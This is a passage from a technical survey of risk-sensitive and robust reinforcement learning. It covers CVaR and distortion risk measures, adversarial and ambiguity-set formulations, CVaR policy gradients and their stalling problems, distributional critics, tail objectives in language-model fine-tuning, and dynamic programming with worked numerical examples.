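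Queeney and Benosman also object that an adversary that intervenes during data collection is dangerous on real equipment. In their experiments, the action-robust method gives the adversary control 5% of the time, or about 50 deliberately bad actions in an episode of 1,000 steps. Training in simulation avoids the danger but requires a fast and accurate simulator. Searching for the worst settings also requires the uncertain quantities to be adjustable.

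### Sorting instead of searching

For a coherent distortion measure, the adversary's problem has an exact solution that requires no training. Let x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ be equally likely returns, let p₁, …, pₙ be the adversary's probabilities, and let P_k = p₁ + … + p_k be the total probability of the k worst returns. Rearranging the average gives

Σ pᵢxᵢ = xₙ − Σ P_k · (x_{k+1} − x_k),

where the sum on the right runs from k = 1 to n − 1. None of the gaps between neighbouring returns is negative, so the adversary wants every P_k to be as large as possible. The risk envelope caps the total probability of any k returns at g(k/n), where g is the distortion function. The average therefore cannot fall below the value it takes when P_k = g(k/n) for every k.

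The rank weights, g(i/n) − g((i − 1)/n) for the i-th worst return, reach all these caps at once. Because g is concave, the weights never increase from worse ranks to better ones, so no set of k returns has more total weight than the k worst, and the weights are permitted. The adversary's best response is therefore to sort the returns and apply these fixed weights.

For the five returns −20, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the gaps between consecutive returns are 24, 2, 2 and 2. Under CVaR at level 0.4, the caps are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so the worst average is 10 − (0.5 × 24 + 2 + 2 + 2) = −8, as before.

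When the policy changes, the returns and their order may change too, but sorting them again gives the new worst case immediately. A learned adversary would need more training to find it, and might fail. The agent is still maximising a minimum, but it can calculate that minimum directly. Queeney and Benosman use this approach to reweight sampled transition models by their predicted values, with data from a single training environment and no interventions.

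### One more number to maximise

For CVaR there is also a way to avoid both the adversary and the sorting. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula replaces the minimisation over probabilities with a maximisation over a target z that has the same value. The whole problem becomes

max over π and z of { z − E[(z − G)₊]/α }.

The policy and the target are now both adjusted to maximize the same score. If every update to either one raises that score, training cannot cycle as it can with two opposed players.

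It can still get stuck. In the delivery robot example, the robot has a 4% chance of getting stuck in the yard, and α = 0.05. The scores for two targets follow.

| Route | Target z = 18 | Target z = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Yard | −12.4 | −12 |
| Footpath | 18 | −20 |

If training starts with the yard and a target of 20, it starts at a local maximum of −12, even though the footpath with a target of 18 scores 18. Switching to the footpath without changing the target lowers the score to −20, because the footpath's certain return of 18 falls short of the target. Changing only the target also lowers the score, as does combining a small change in the target with a small probability of taking the footpath. One remedy is to find the best policy for each of many targets and compare the results. In problems with several steps, those policies generally need to track the reward earned so far.

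Every other coherent distortion measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, so the agent can also maximise it over the policy and one target per level. For the Wang transform with five equally likely returns, the agent needs at most five targets.

Both approaches need samples from the reference distribution, which gives an adversary an advantage when failures are rare. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 trips, a sample of 1,000 trips has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Neither sorting nor choosing a target can give weight to an event missing from the sample. An adversary that can cause the failure can do so on every trip, so the robot gets plenty of practice handling it. Pinto and colleagues introduced their adversary partly because bad trajectories are hard to collect by ordinary sampling.

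### When minimax is just as easy

Some minimax problems also have an inner problem that is easy to solve. If the yard's failure rate lies between 2% and 10%, the worst case for crossing it is 10%, so no search is needed. If the adversary may move a fixed total probability between next states, the worst-case value is a distortion risk measure, which can be computed by sorting the next states by value.

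When the adversary must stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of κ from the reference distribution, the worst average return is the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) at level e^(−κ), and computing it requires a search over only one parameter, β. With an estimated failure rate of 4% and κ = 0.05, the adversary can raise the rate to about 11.5%, which lowers the average return from 18.4 to 15.4. The set of distributions the adversary can choose from is also centred on the reference distribution, so the method can estimate the worst average from samples.

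In a rectangular robust MDP, one of these solutions can go inside each Bellman update. Grand-Clément shows how to extend the classical algorithms for ordinary MDPs to this setting. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that, for a general rectangular set, every update contains a separate optimisation problem. The computational case for risk measures is therefore strongest when the alternative is an adversary that chooses forces or simulator settings, because there is usually no formula for the worst choice.

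Minimax also needs no probabilities. A designer who knows only that a load weighs between 0 and 2 kg can already specify the minimax problem. To use CVaR, the designer would have to invent a distribution over loads, and that distribution would determine which loads count as the worst 5%.

### Doubt about the reference distribution

A risk measure reweights a reference distribution, but the reference may itself be wrong. A cautious designer can then judge each policy by its worst score over a set 𝒬 of possible references:

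max over π of min over Q in 𝒬 of ρ_Q(G),

where ρ_Q is the risk measure computed with Q as the reference. This adds a second adversary, who chooses the reference before the first one reweights it.

An adversary and CVaR can sometimes be combined into a single CVaR. Suppose the true probability of each outcome is at most K times its reference probability. CVaR allows a further factor of 1/α, so the total factor is K/α. For a single random draw, the worst-case CVaR at level α is therefore the ordinary CVaR at level α/K. For the five returns with α = 0.4 and K = 2, this is CVaR at level 0.2, which is −20. The sorting argument still applies, so there is no inner problem to solve.

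Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, state the same equality for decisions over many steps, where K limits the factor by which each transition probability can increase. The equality does not hold in general, because these factors multiply from step to step. For the two fair coins, with K = 2 and α = 1, the worst average is 0, but CVaR at level 1/2 is 0.5. Over n steps, the level may have to be as low as α/Kⁿ to cover the worst case.

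The version for Kullback–Leibler sets replaces the robust CVaR with EVaR at a lower level, which can be too optimistic even for a single step. Suppose an outcome worth 0 has a reference probability of 40% and an outcome worth 1 has 60%. A divergence limit of 0.0204 lets the adversary raise the probability of the bad outcome to 50%, so the worst-case CVaR at level 0.5 is 0, but the EVaR that is supposed to equal it is about 0.04.

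Ni and Lai also let the limit K vary with the state and action, since a robot may know some parts of its environment better than others. They define a new coherent measure, NCVaR, through its risk envelope. Fixed rank weights cannot reproduce it, because the cap on an outcome's reweighting depends on where the outcome occurs as well as on its rank. Each update of their value iteration must find the worst reweighting at every state, action and risk level. Interpolating between 21 risk levels keeps these inner problems concave and manageable. The recursion also swaps the order of the maximisation over later actions and the adversary's minimisation, which is not generally valid for CVaR.

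In the experiments, an agent crosses a grid with 80 obstacles, where a collision costs 40 and a safe move costs 1. With α = 0.48 and K = 2, the method plans with CVaR at level 0.24 and chooses a longer path. This shows that the agent becomes more cautious, but because the experiments compare planned paths and values in the original grid, they do not test whether the policy performs better when the transition probabilities change.

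### Risk measures inside a Wasserstein ball

Another kind of uncertainty set contains every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the reference, so it can include outcomes to which the reference assigns zero probability. In *Robust Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Jaimungal, Pesenti and colleagues (2021) combined such a set with an objective that weights the utilities of outcomes by rank. They kept an explicit adversary, using one set of gradient steps to improve the policy and another to search for the worst distribution near the one the policy produces. They tested the method on portfolio allocation, where it beat a benchmark, and on statistical arbitrage.

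Coache and Jaimungal (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, apply the idea at every step of a nested objective. Their set contains not transition models but distributions of the reward plus the value of what follows. The adversary may shift the distribution by a distance of at most ε, measured as the root-mean-square gap between the quantile functions.

For a coherent distortion measure, this adversary turns out to be redundant. Suppose it lowers the quantile at rank u by h(u). The score falls by the integral of g′(u)h(u), and for a given root-mean-square size of h this is largest when h is proportional to g′. The worst score is therefore

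ρ(Z) − ε · √( ∫₀¹ g′(u)² du ).

For CVaR, the penalty is ε/√α. With α = 0.4 and ε = 1, the adversary lowers the worst 40% of returns by 1.58 points, and the score of the five returns drops from −8 to −9.58. The penalty does not depend on the returns. If ε and g are the same in every state, the penalty is the same for every policy over a fixed number of steps, so the robust and non-robust problems have the same optimal policies.

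A tolerance that varies between states can change the policy. Coache and Jaimungal concentrate on another option, requiring every distribution in the ball to have the same mean and variance as the original. They derive a formula for the worst distribution in this smaller set too, but the formula depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, so the penalty now differs between policies.

The constraint has a drawback when ε is large, because the score for CVaR then becomes the mean minus √(1/α − 1) standard deviations, which violates monotonicity. For example, a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. At α = 0.1 and ε = 4, the adversary can replace it with a 10% chance of losing 8 and a 90% chance of gaining 2, which has the same mean and variance. The ticket's robust CVaR is therefore −8, so the agent prefers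 a certain return of 0, even though the ticket can never lose anything.

The algorithm needs no adversary network because the formula gives the worst distribution. It uses four networks, which represent the policy, the distribution of future costs, the mean of those costs and the robust risk. To train the risk network, Coache and Jaimungal use scoring functions, which are losses that are lowest on average when the estimate is correct. Squared error is such a loss for the mean. No such loss exists for CVaR alone, but one does exist for estimating CVaR and VaR together.

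They tested the method on a simulated portfolio of eight stocks with 12 trading periods over six months. The objective was only mildly risk-averse, averaging the worst 90% or 80% of outcomes. Without the ambiguity set, the agent mixed stocks with high returns and stocks with low volatility. As the tolerance ε increased, the portfolio moved towards equal weights and profits fell. The experiment measures the profit lost to the additional caution, but not the benefit in a market that behaves differently from the simulator. To choose ε, they suggest designing a test environment and taking the smallest value that performs reasonably well there while keeping the policy close to the original optimum.

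### CVaR from corrupted human feedback

The reward can be uncertain as well as the environment. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers an agent that never sees a numerical reward. After each episode, a person says whether they prefer the agent's behaviour to a fixed reference trajectory. An attacker sees each answer and can flip up to C answers in total. The agent has to infer the reward from these answers and maximise the static CVaR of its return.

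A false answer does the most damage when it concerns features of behaviour about which the agent has little other information. The algorithm therefore gives such comparisons less weight, set before the answer arrives. This limits how far any one false answer can move the reward estimate. Adding up that limit over C false answers gives the amount by which to widen the confidence set, the range of rewards that remain plausible.

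The planner then chooses a reward from this confidence set, a target z and a policy that together maximise CVaR. This is the same joint maximisation as before, with the reward as an extra variable. The planner is optimistic in that it uses the most favourable plausible reward, so that it tries promising behaviour and learns from the answers. "Robust" here means that learning succeeds despite false answers. Guarding against the worst plausible reward would reintroduce an inner problem, a minimisation over the confidence set.

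CVaR magnifies the effect of errors. Suppose a return is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, where p is at most α. Its CVaR is 1 − p/α, so at α = 0.05 an error of one percentage point in p changes the score by 0.2. Ni and Lai bound the regret, the total shortfall in CVaR compared with always using the best policy. Over N episodes, the main term for ordinary uncertainty about the reward grows with √(N/α), while the term for flipped answers grows with C/α. At α = 0.2, these terms are about 2.2 and 5 times as large as for the mean. If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound gains another term proportional to 1/α.

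The experiments used a small two-step problem with nine possible controllers, α = 0.2 and 6,000 episodes. With 20 flipped answers and known transition probabilities, the weighted method's average regret was 2,603 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with about 5,370 to 5,500 without the weighting. Learning the transition probabilities increased the weighted method's regret by 890 to 977.

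A third method, which assumed that all answers were honest, sometimes had lower regret than the other two, but its confidence set was too narrow. With known transition probabilities and 80 flipped answers, its set excluded the true reward at some point during training in all ten trials, whereas the weighted method's set always contained it.

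## Training on the CVaR of the return from sampled episodes

An agent can improve the CVaR of its return by trial and error, without a model of its environment. Policy gradient methods run the current policy for a batch of episodes, use the batch to estimate which direction of change in the policy's parameters θ (such as neural network weights) would raise the objective, and shift θ that way. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived this direction for static CVaR in 2015. Their method, CVaR-PG, is still the baseline in recent work such as *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026).

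### One update from ten episodes

Each update has four steps.

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record each return R.
2. Estimate VaR by the α-quantile q of the N returns.
3. Keep the episodes with R ≤ q.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction

(1/(αN)) · Σ (R − q) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where the outer sum runs over the kept episodes and the inner sum over the steps of each one. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the change in θ that most quickly makes action a likelier in state s. Because R − q is never positive, every kept episode pushes the policy away from the actions taken in it, and the worst episodes push hardest.

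This direction follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, in which CVaR is the maximum over z of z − E[(z − G)₊]/α, reached when z equals the VaR, q. Changing the policy slightly also moves the best z, but this has no first-order effect because the expression is flat in z at its maximum. One can therefore hold z at q and differentiate only −E[(q − G)₊]/α. The policy affects this average through the probability p(τ) of each episode τ, and since ∇p = p∇log p, the gradient is the average of −(q − G)₊/α times ∇log p(τ). The log-probability of an episode is a sum of action terms and transition terms. The transition terms don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient, and the agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

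Suppose a robot chooses to drive fast or slowly at the start of each trip, with equal probability. Its only parameter is the log-odds of driving fast, so ∇log π is 0.5 for a fast trip and −0.5 for a slow one. Ten trips give these returns:

| Speed | Returns |
|---|---|
| Fast | −20, 2, 13, 15, 17, 19 |
| Slow | −6, 9, 11, 12 |

At α = 0.3 the tail consists of −20, −6 and 2, so q is 2 and the estimated CVaR is −8. The trip that returned 2 has a weight of zero. The other two contribute −22 × 0.5 = −11 and −8 × (−0.5) = 4, so the direction is (−11 + 4)/3 = −2.33. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of driving fast falls from 50% to 44%.

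An ordinary policy gradient weights each of the ten trips by its return minus the mean of 7.2. The resulting gradient estimate is +0.28, so the robot would drive fast slightly more often.

### Gradients for other risk measures

A spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, so its gradient is the same weighted average of their gradients. For example, an objective that is half mean and half CVaR would move the robot's parameter by (0.28 − 2.33)/2 = −1.03 per unit of step size. In general, each episode's weight is a concave function of its return, whose slope at a given return is the rank weight g′ there. Every episode therefore has some influence under the Wang transform.

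In 2015, Tamar and other colleagues also derived a gradient for coherent measures in general. A coherent measure is the minimum of E[wG] over permitted weightings w of the episodes, and by the same argument about a flat optimum, one can hold the worst weighting w* fixed when differentiating. If w only has to stay within fixed bounds and average one, the gradient is the average of w*(G − λ)∇log p, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint on the average. For CVaR, w* is 1/α in the tail and 0 elsewhere, and λ is q.

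Other constraints on w add more terms, but sometimes there is a direct formula. For entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), one fixes β at its optimal value and weights each episode by −exp(−βR)/β, divided by the batch average of exp(−βR).

Nested measures are harder to optimise because the worst case reweights the transitions at every step. Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, note that computing the gradient then requires knowing the transition model, and give this as one reason to optimise a static measure instead.

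### Why training can stall

CVaR-PG discards most of the episodes it samples. At α = 0.1, only two episodes in a batch of 20 are in the tail. If the quantile estimate q is the second-lowest return, the episode with that return has zero weight, so the lowest-return episode alone determines the update.

The update is also zero when all the returns in the tail are equal, because R − q is then zero for each of them. Luo and Delage saw this in a maze where the agent loses one point per step and episodes stop after 100 steps. An agent that wanders until the time limit gets the same return every time, unless it enters the one square with a random reward.

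Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a flat stretch a tail barrier and analyse how long it can stall training. Suppose some episodes reach the goal with varying returns and the rest time out with the same low return. With 20 episodes and α = 0.1, the policy changes only if fewer than two episodes time out.

| Share of episodes that reach the goal | Chance that a batch changes the policy |
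|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 74% |

A policy that already succeeds half the time would have only a 2% chance of changing at all in 1,000 updates.

A related problem, which Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success", is that good episodes rarely enter the tail, so the agent learns nothing from them. Without a barrier, the agent can still learn to avoid its worst failures, but it has to find good behaviour by moving away from bad behaviour, even when the batch contains successful episodes.

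Both problems are easy to miss because they look like slow learning in a plot of average return. Recording how many episodes have a nonzero weight in each update helps identify them. If the number is often zero, the tail is flat. If it is rarely zero, but many episodes succeed and none of them enter the tail for hundreds of updates, the problem is probably blindness to success.

### Learning from the discarded episodes

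Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. A risk schedule starts by training on the whole batch and gradually lowers α, so the agent learns to succeed before it concentrates on failures. A sampler makes dangerous conditions more common during training, and importance weights correct for the changed frequencies. If ice occurs on 5% of trips and the sampler raises this to 50%, each icy trip counts one-tenth as much. The sampler requires control over the environment's randomness, which usually means a simulator.

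Luo and Delage review three alternatives that don't need such control. One mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, and works mainly when the two policies should act alike in most states. Another, predictive CVaR-PG, trains a network to estimate the probability that an episode will end in the tail, and multiplies each reward by that probability.

The third, return capping, replaces each return with the smaller of R and a cap q. This leaves the CVaR problem unchanged when q is the VaR of the optimal policy, because −(q − R)₊ equals min(R, q) − q. In the ten-trip example, a cap of 2 turns the returns into −20, −6 and eight 2s, with a mean of −1. Subtracting this mean gives each of the eight better trips a weight of +3, so they now reinforce the speeds chosen in them. The direction becomes −1.33 instead of −2.33. Both estimate the same gradient, but capping uses all ten trips. However,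 the optimal policy's VaR is normally unknown in advance.

Luo and Delage propose quantile gradients. Their objective is

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α(G) + ω · (average of VaR_β(G) over β from 0 to α).

The two parts are equal by definition, so the weight ω affects only how the algorithm estimates the gradient, not which policy is best. The algorithm uses CVaR-PG for the first part. For the second, it can use every step of every episode, because quantiles of the return, unlike CVaR, satisfy a form of Bellman equation.

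A network estimates ten quantiles of the remaining return for each state. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a level β between 0 and α and uses the corresponding quantile as the target. If the target is 5 and the agent earns 2, the remaining target is 3 (ignoring discounting), and β becomes the lowest level at which the next state's quantile reaches 3. An action's advantage is the current β minus the probability of falling short of the target after taking it. At β = 0.1, an action with a 4% chance of falling short has an advantage of +0.06, and one with a 15% chance has −0.05. The algorithm also learns from successful episodes, because they provide evidence about these probabilities.

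Luo and Delage compared the methods on three tasks, with 20 episodes per update and ten random seeds. In the maze, with α = 0.1, the shortest route crosses a square whose reward has the usual mean of −1 but a standard deviation of 30. This noise alone lowers the CVaR of the short route by about 53 points, so a long detour around the square is worthwhile. CVaR-PG failed to learn a reasonable policy. Predictive CVaR-PG improved at first and then failed. Return capping reached high returns but did not take the detour with every seed, even though they gave it the correct cap. The quantile method quickly settled on the detour.

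The other two tasks used α = 0.2. In a lunar landing game, landing on the right half of the ground added noise with a standard deviation of 100, and only the quantile method landed on the left almost every time. In a pole-balancing task, CVaR-PG avoided the noisy region but learned slowly. Predictive CVaR-PG and return capping earned high returns but did not consistently avoid the region. The quantile method did well at both avoiding the region and earning high returns.

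The noise in these tasks has a mean of zero or leaves the average step reward unchanged, so acting cautiously sacrifices little average reward, and the safe behaviour is easy to identify. Problems where safety requires giving up a lot of average reward could be harder. It is also unknown whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start. Reducing ω to zero during training restores the convergence properties of CVaR-PG.

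### Critics that learn the whole distribution

A distributional critic predicts many quantiles of the return after an action, rather than just the average, and often learns them by quantile regression. To estimate the 10% quantile, for example, each observed return above the estimate raises it by 0.1 units and each return below lowers it by 0.9 units. The estimate settles where a tenth of the returns fall below it. The critic can learn before an episode ends by replacing the observed returns with the reward plus the discounted quantiles it predicts for the next state.

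In 2018 Dabney and colleagues used distributional critics to choose actions with distortion risk measures. Given a distortion function g, the agent draws v uniformly between 0 and 1, takes the predicted quantile of the return at rank g⁻¹(v), and averages over many draws for each action. It then chooses the action with the highest average. For CVaR the rank is αv, so every draw comes from the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the Wang transform the rank is Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − η), which shifts the draws towards bad outcomes without excluding good ones. Changing the agent's attitude to risk requires only a different g when it chooses actions.

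The method became popular because it is simple, but it reapplies the risk measure in every state. Moghimi and Ku, citing Lim and Malik, warn that the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal for either the static or the nested measure. Reapplying the measure is why the agent in Gagne and Dayan's decision tree abandons the plan with the best static CVaR.

A critic can also estimate VaR and CVaR together directly by minimising a scoring function. Many scoring functions have the correct minimum but behave differently during training. Zhang and Godin found in their hedging experiments that functions that respond strongly to extreme losses gave the most accurate estimates when the tail contained enough samples, but functions whose gradients level off were more stable when tail samples were very sparse. They also had to add a constant to the value estimates, because training was unstable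 or diverged without it. The constant moves the estimates to a range where the scoring function is more strongly curved, and it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Actor-critic methods for static measures

Under static CVaR, the agent must consider at every point whether the return for the whole episode will end below q. If q is 10 and the agent has earned 8, it falls short only if it earns less than 2 from then on (again without discounting). If it has lost 5 so far, it needs 15. A lucky agent therefore guards against only the very worst remaining outcomes, while an unlucky one acts almost as if it were maximising the average.

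Moghimi and Ku build this into an actor-critic method for any spectral measure with bounded weights. The critic's input includes the reward earned so far and the accumulated discount. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Use the critic's quantiles for the whole return to compute the concave function h that scores complete episodes. For CVaR, h rises with slope 1/α up to q and is flat above it.
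2. Hold h fixed and improve the policy's average of h(G) with ordinary actor-critic updates.

The first step has an exact formula, and the second is a standard problem because it maximises an average. Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never decreases from one round to the next if each step is carried out fully, and that the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero. These results do not rule out getting stuck at a local maximum. The neural network version only approximates both steps.

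They tested the method on a simulated HIV treatment that lasts 1,000 days, with an objective of 40% mean and 60% CVaR at level 0.1. They added the static objective to two actor-critic algorithms, TD3 and AC. A third algorithm, DSAC, applied the same measure again in each state. In the scores below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

| Algorithm | Mean, risk-neutral | Mean, risk-averse | CVaR, risk-neutral | CVaR, risk-averse |
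|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, static | 71.7 | 100.3 | 44.6 | 53.8 |
| AC, static | 48.1 | 55.0 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| DSAC, per state | 81.2 | 87.9 | 27.7 | 30.8 |

TD3 with the static objective did best on both measures. Even risk-neutral TD3 had a higher CVaR than risk-averse DSAC, so much of that lead comes from the underlying algorithm. Compared with their own risk-neutral versions, the static methods gained 9.2 and 5.5 points of CVaR and the per-state method gained 3.1. The CVaR scores had standard deviations of 5 to 11 points across five seeds, so the ranking of these gains is uncertain. The averages rose too, so the risk-neutral agents had not found the policy with the best average. Risk-averse training apparently improved learning in addition to making the agents more cautious.

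The loss in average return from risk aversion is clearer in an offline experiment, where the agents learned only from recorded trades. They divided money among a US share fund, a gold fund and cash in episodes of 63 trading days. Moghimi and Ku trained the agents on the first 80% of prices from 2005 to 2024 and tested them on the rest. Averages and CVaRs are scaled so that the risk-neutral expert that generated the trades scores 100.

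| Strategy | Average | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100.0 | 0.8 | 24.3% |
| 20% mean, 80% CVaR | 84.5 | 30.7 | 15.3% |
| CVaR only | 87.4 | 33.2 | 24.5% |
| Equal split, no learning | 89.0 | 40.8 | 3.6% |

The mixed objective lowered the average return by about 15% but made the tail much better. Training on CVaR alone gave inconsistent results, with a standard deviation of 41 points in CVaR between seeds. An equal split among the three assets beat both risk-averse policies on every measure. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to the data, which came from an agent that traded aggressively. Offline methods keep the learned policy close to the behaviour in the data, which included nothing like a steady, diversified portfolio.

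### Tail objectives for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce responses that score well under a reward model, which developers train on people's preferences. A response y to a prompt x has the regularised return

G = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where r is the reward and the second term penalises departures from a reference model. Each action adds a token, a word or part of one, and the next state is simply the text so far. The transitions involve no chance, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's own sampling.

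*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to batches of responses to different prompts, so the tail consists largely of responses to prompts that tend to produce toxic or negative text. Training starts from a model fine-tuned on positive examples. It uses whole batches at first, then gradually narrows each batch to the worst responses, following Greenberg and colleagues' schedule. The experiments trained GPT-2 and GPT-J (six billion parameters) to continue film reviews in a positive tone and other texts without toxicity, and separate classifiers scored the results.

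The tail objective's largest improvements over ordinary RLHF were on the riskiest prompts, and Chaudhary and colleagues report that it also raised the average score across all prompts. However, the scores measure the tone of a continuation, not whether it makes sense. In one example, a scathing review breaks off after "The acting", and the risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic". The classifier gave this continuation 0.69 and the ordinary model's −1.50.

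*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead computes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. The tail therefore consists of the lowest-reward responses sampled for each prompt, whether the prompt is easy or hard. The paper also trains one model for a range of α, so a user can choose a low α for medical advice and a higher one for creative writing.

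A second network predicts the tail threshold for each prompt and α. At α = 0.1, a response that scores below the threshold lowers it nine times as much as a response that scores above raises it, so the updates balance when a tenth of responses fall below. To make the language model depend on α, Liu and colleagues add several sets of adjustments to some of its parameters and use a small network to set the mixture. This controlled risk more reliably than stating α in the prompt. In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as separate models trained for individual risk levels.

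Yet the best policy for this objective doesn't depend on α. For a given prompt, the policy with the highest average G gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting this into G cancels the reward, so every response has the same regularised return, and CVaR equals the mean at every α. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and this policy already has the highest mean. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1, the optimal policy chooses the better response 73% of the time, and G is 0.62 for both.

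Any effect of α must therefore come from networks that cannot represent this optimum or from training that stops before reaching it. Applying CVaR to the reward alone and subtracting the average penalty separately would make α affect the optimum itself. In the example, α = 0.5 would then raise the probability of the better response from 73% to 88%. Average reward would also rise, but the policy would move further from the reference model, increasing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.11 to 0.33.

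Both methods also take the reward model as given. If it scores a harmful response highly, that response never enters the tail.

### How many test episodes a tail estimate needs

At α = 0.01, only ten of 1,000 test episodes fall in the tail. This may be enough if the returns have light tails. For normally distributed returns, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is about 0.15 standard deviations of the return, or 4.6 times the standard error of the mean.

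Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Suppose each episode under a policy returns −1,000 with probability 0.001 and 10 otherwise. The policy's CVaR at level 0.01 is −91. But 37% of tests with 1,000 episodes contain no disaster and give an estimate of 10, while a test with two disasters gives −192. On average, the estimate is slightly too high because the target is chosen to maximize it on the same data. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate from several candidates adds to this upward bias.

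A confidence bound makes the uncertainty explicit. Any fixed target z gives a lower bound on CVaR, namely z − E[(z − G)₊]/α, so it is enough to bound the average shortfall. Let a be the lowest possible return, fix z before the test, and let m be the average of (z − R)₊/(z − a) over n independent episodes. A standard Chernoff bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1 then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

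CVaR_α(G) ≥ z − ((z − a)/α) · ( m + c + √(c² + 2mc) ), where c = log(1/δ)/n.

If the test of the disaster-prone policy contains no disaster, then m = 0 for z = 10. With a = −1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is −595, far below the true value of −91. Unlike the estimate of 10, however, the bound allows for disasters that did not occur in the test.

The bound is tightest when z is close to VaR, which one can estimate from earlier runs. Its precision then depends mainly on how many episodes fall in the tail. Suppose the lowest possible return is −100, z is 0, and a fraction α of test episodes have returns below 0, averaging −30. The estimated CVaR is −30, and the 95% bounds are as follows.

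| Episodes in the tail | Test episodes at α = 0.01 | Lower bound on CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | −100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | −47 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | −35 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | −31 |

With ten tail episodes, the formula gives a number below −100, so the test provides no new information. Moghimi and Ku's trading experiments used 10,000 simulated episodes at α = 0.2, so 2,000 were in the tail.

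A tester comparing ten policies on the same test can divide δ by ten so that all ten bounds hold simultaneously. If running more episodes is impractical, the tester can oversample dangerous conditions in a simulator and reweight the results, as in training. This helps only with dangers the tester thought to include.

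## Computing CVaR-optimal policies by dynamic programming

Training on sampled episodes improves a policy's static CVaR gradually and can stop at a local maximum. For a small problem with a known transition model, dynamic programming can find the best policy, as value iteration does for the average return. For static CVaR, the state must also include some information about the past.

### Why the original states are not enough

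Suppose a robot's first delivery earns 0 or 8 points with equal probability. Either way, the robot then arrives at the same depot, where it can take a safe job that earns 3 points or a risky job that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The objective is the CVaR at level 0.5 of the undiscounted total.

| Choice after earning 0 | Choice after earning 8 | Possible returns | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
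| Safe | Safe | 3 (50%), 11 (50%) | 3 |
| Safe | Gamble | 3 (50%), 8 (25%), 18 (25%) | 3 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 8, 10, 18 (25% each) | 4 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0 (25%), 10 (25%), 11 (50%) | 5 |

Under the best plan, the robot's action in the same state depends on how the episode started. After a poor start, the episode will fall in the worst half whatever the robot does, so only the average matters and the gamble is better. After a good start, the gamble is worse, because its bad outcome would put the episode in the worst half and its good outcome would not raise the score.

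A Bellman equation on the original states assigns the depot one value and one rule for choosing an action, so it cannot represent this plan. Randomizing at the depot does not help either, because a robot that gambles there with probability p, regardless of its earnings so far, scores 3 + p, which is at most 4.

### Adding the remaining threshold

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns the problem into maximising z − E[(z − G)₊]/α over a policy and a threshold z. For a fixed z, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall below z. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used this in 2011 to solve the problem by dynamic programming. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga et al., 2026) restates the method for rewards.

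The state gains one number, the remaining threshold w, which is what the agent still has to earn to reach z. Because of discounting, a reward r changes it from w to (w − r)/γ. If U(s, w) is the smallest expected shortfall from state s, then

U(s, w) = min over a of γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′, (w − r)/γ),

and U equals w₊ when the episode ends. After solving this equation, one computes z − U(s₀, z)/α for every starting threshold, where s₀ is the starting state, and picks the best. The agent then follows the corresponding policy and updates w after each reward. Bäuerle and Ott proved that a policy of this kind is optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history.

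In the example, the safe job leaves a shortfall of (w − 3)₊ and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of w₊/2 + (w − 10)₊/2. The safe job is better when w is between 0 and 6, and the gamble is better above 6. Working back to the start gives these scores:

| Starting threshold z | After earning 0 | After earning 8 | Expected shortfall | Score, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to go, safe | Threshold passed, either | 0.5 | 3 |
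| 8 | 8 to go, gamble | Threshold reached, either | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 to go, gamble | 2 to go, safe | 2.5 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 to go, gamble | 4 to go, safe | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 15 to go, gamble | 7 to go, gamble | 6.75 | 1.5 |

Any threshold from 10 to 11 gives the maximum of 5 and the best plan from the first table. Thresholds from 3 to 6 all give the same value, 3, so a search that starts low and moves in small steps can stall there.

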